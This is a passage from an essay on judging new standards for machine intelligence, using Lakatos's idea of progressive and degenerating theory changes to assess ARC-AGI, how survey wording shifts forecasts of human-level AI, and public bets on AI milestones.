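*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, proposes a way to tell honest new standards from evasive ones, based on the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos's work on how scientists may change a theory that has run into trouble. Lakatos called a change degenerating if it only accounts for known observations and progressive if it also leads to new ones. Ptolemy's followers kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits, a degenerating change because, according to the essay, it led to no new observations. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers who trusted Newton made a progressive change by suggesting that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where to look, and Johann Galle found Neptune there in 1846.

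By analogy, a critic who raises the bar for AI should attach new predictions to the new standard, not use it only to protect the conclusion that machines aren't intelligent. In the essay, ARC-AGI counts as progressive in this sense because each version specifies in advance the abilities that machines are expected to lack. For version 3, these were exploring, building a model of the game, setting goals and planning.

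The test is good, but ARC-AGI passes it less easily than the essay suggests. Leading models did badly on version 3, as predicted, but that was a safe prediction because the designers had selected tasks that are hard for AI.

Before the launch, ARC Prize made a riskier prediction, that machines would need many more moves than people even in games the machines could finish. This prediction failed. When GPT-6 Astra could keep its reasoning, it needed about half as many moves per level as the median person. The foundation reported this plainly, which a critic who was only protecting a conclusion would not have done.

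Even so, the result doesn't settle whether Astra is more intelligent than people by Chollet's definition. The number of moves measures experience, but his formula also counts prior knowledge, and Astra had learned from far more text than anyone could read. By cost, people look more efficient than Astra. Its run cost about $17,000, enough to pay the foundation's human volunteers for more than 1,300 attempts at a game.

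Chollet's 2019 prediction, that a machine as good as people at the puzzles could learn a wide range of tasks, is harder to judge. The large models that now solve the puzzles can do a wide range of tasks, but training on text had taught them many of these before they could solve the puzzles. The contest entries are a better test. Yi-Chia Chen's program won the 2026 contest with 91.25% on version 2. If it can't learn ordinary human tasks from a few demonstrations, the prediction was wrong, but nobody seems to have tested whether it can.

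Lakatos also required some predictions to come true. In 1859 Urbain Le Verrier, whose calculations had led Galle to Neptune, proposed another unseen planet, which he called Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers looked for Vulcan for decades, but it doesn't exist. Le Verrier had been honest in both cases. A new standard for AI can also be proposed honestly and still measure something that doesn't matter.

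Not every legitimate standard needs a prediction. A hospital may refuse to use a diagnostic program until it makes fewer mistakes, because mistakes hurt patients. French didn't need a new prediction when a machine passed the Turing test, because he had rejected the test 35 years earlier. The proposal applies best to someone who accepted one standard as a sign of intelligence and now offers another. Goertzel's remark that GPT-6 Astra lacks a creative spark is weak under the proposal, because he didn't name anything a machine without the spark couldn't do.

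Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans a fourth version of its test for early 2027, aimed at an "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. Before anyone had mastered version 3, the foundation said that doing so would not prove AGI, so it isn't breaking a promise by adding another version. But Chollet defined intelligence as efficient learning, and inventing something is not obviously the same as learning it. If the fourth version measures only invention, the foundation will have changed what it measures as well as how hard the test is, and it should explain why.

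### How wording changes forecasts

Forecasts of human-level AI depend heavily on how the question describes the target. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. When the survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the median answer was 2116.

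The 69-year gap is odd. If an occupation is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second milestone shouldn't come later. Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the second milestone also requires economic deployment, but the survey told people to consider feasibility and ignore adoption in both cases. Perhaps researchers read "occupation" as a whole job, with its customers and emergencies, and "task" as something like a benchmark. A newspaper could have used the same survey to report that human-level AI was either 24 or 93 years away.

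Smaller changes, such as how a survey question is framed, also affect forecasts. Researchers can ask for the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of being reached, or for the chance that it will be reached within a certain number of years. The answers should agree, but according to Sarma and colleagues, such differences in framing can shift estimates by 10 to 15 years.

More recent surveys set other targets. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Both forecasts assumed that it would happen this century, so people who doubted that would give a later date or none. The word "every" also makes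 the target very demanding, since falling short in a single occupation could delay it for years. The institute collected the answers in April and May, before the mathematical results of the autumn.

Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) covers a narrower question: whether AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Of the Anthropic staff who responded, 91% expected that it would, compared with 39% of American adults. Anthropic's employees know a lot about AI, but they also chose to work there and have a financial stake in its success, so neither figure is an obvious best guess. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do.

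That agreement bears on whether the AI effect distorts forecasts. No study seems to have shown that people who raise their standards for intelligence make worse forecasts, or that forecasters in general raise their standards. A distortion is plausible, since people who dismiss each success as mere calculation might always expect general AI to be far off and be surprised when it arrives. But in Anthropic's surveys, the public was more cautious about the future without thinking much less of present machines.

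The limited evidence points slightly the other way. Grace and colleagues had asked the same two questions in 2022, and a year later the median forecast was 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations. If researchers had been raising the bar as fast as machines improved, the forecast dates should not have moved closer. Researchers could still have raised it a little, so that the dates moved less than they would have with a fixed bar. Finding out would require asking the same forecasters, before and after a major advance, exactly what a machine would need to do to reach the milestone.

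### Bets with written terms

A bet makes people write down what would count before they know the result, so neither side can later claim to have meant something else. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky recorded their probabilities that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky said at least 16%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Because Yudkowsky had given this at least twice the probability Christiano had, the result favours his judgment by about two to one, which is modest evidence that he understands AI progress better.

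Marcus has made two such offers. In May 2022 he proposed to bet Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not reach AGI by 2029. To qualify, a machine would have to do at least three of five tasks Marcus listed. The five included following the plot of a film, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk did not take the bet.

At the end of 2024 Marcus agreed on a different list of ten tasks with Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage bet $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000 that AI would be able to do eight of them by the end of 2027. Several of the tasks, such as writing a book of Pulitzer quality or making a Nobel-calibre discovery with little human help, are much harder than those of 2022. Marcus hadn't moved the goalposts, because Brundage accepted the new terms and anyone can still check the old list. But "Pulitzer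 quality" is a matter of taste, and a judge who admired a novel might think less of it after learning that a machine wrote it. It would be fairer to mix the machine's books with ones by people and hide the names until the judges have decided.
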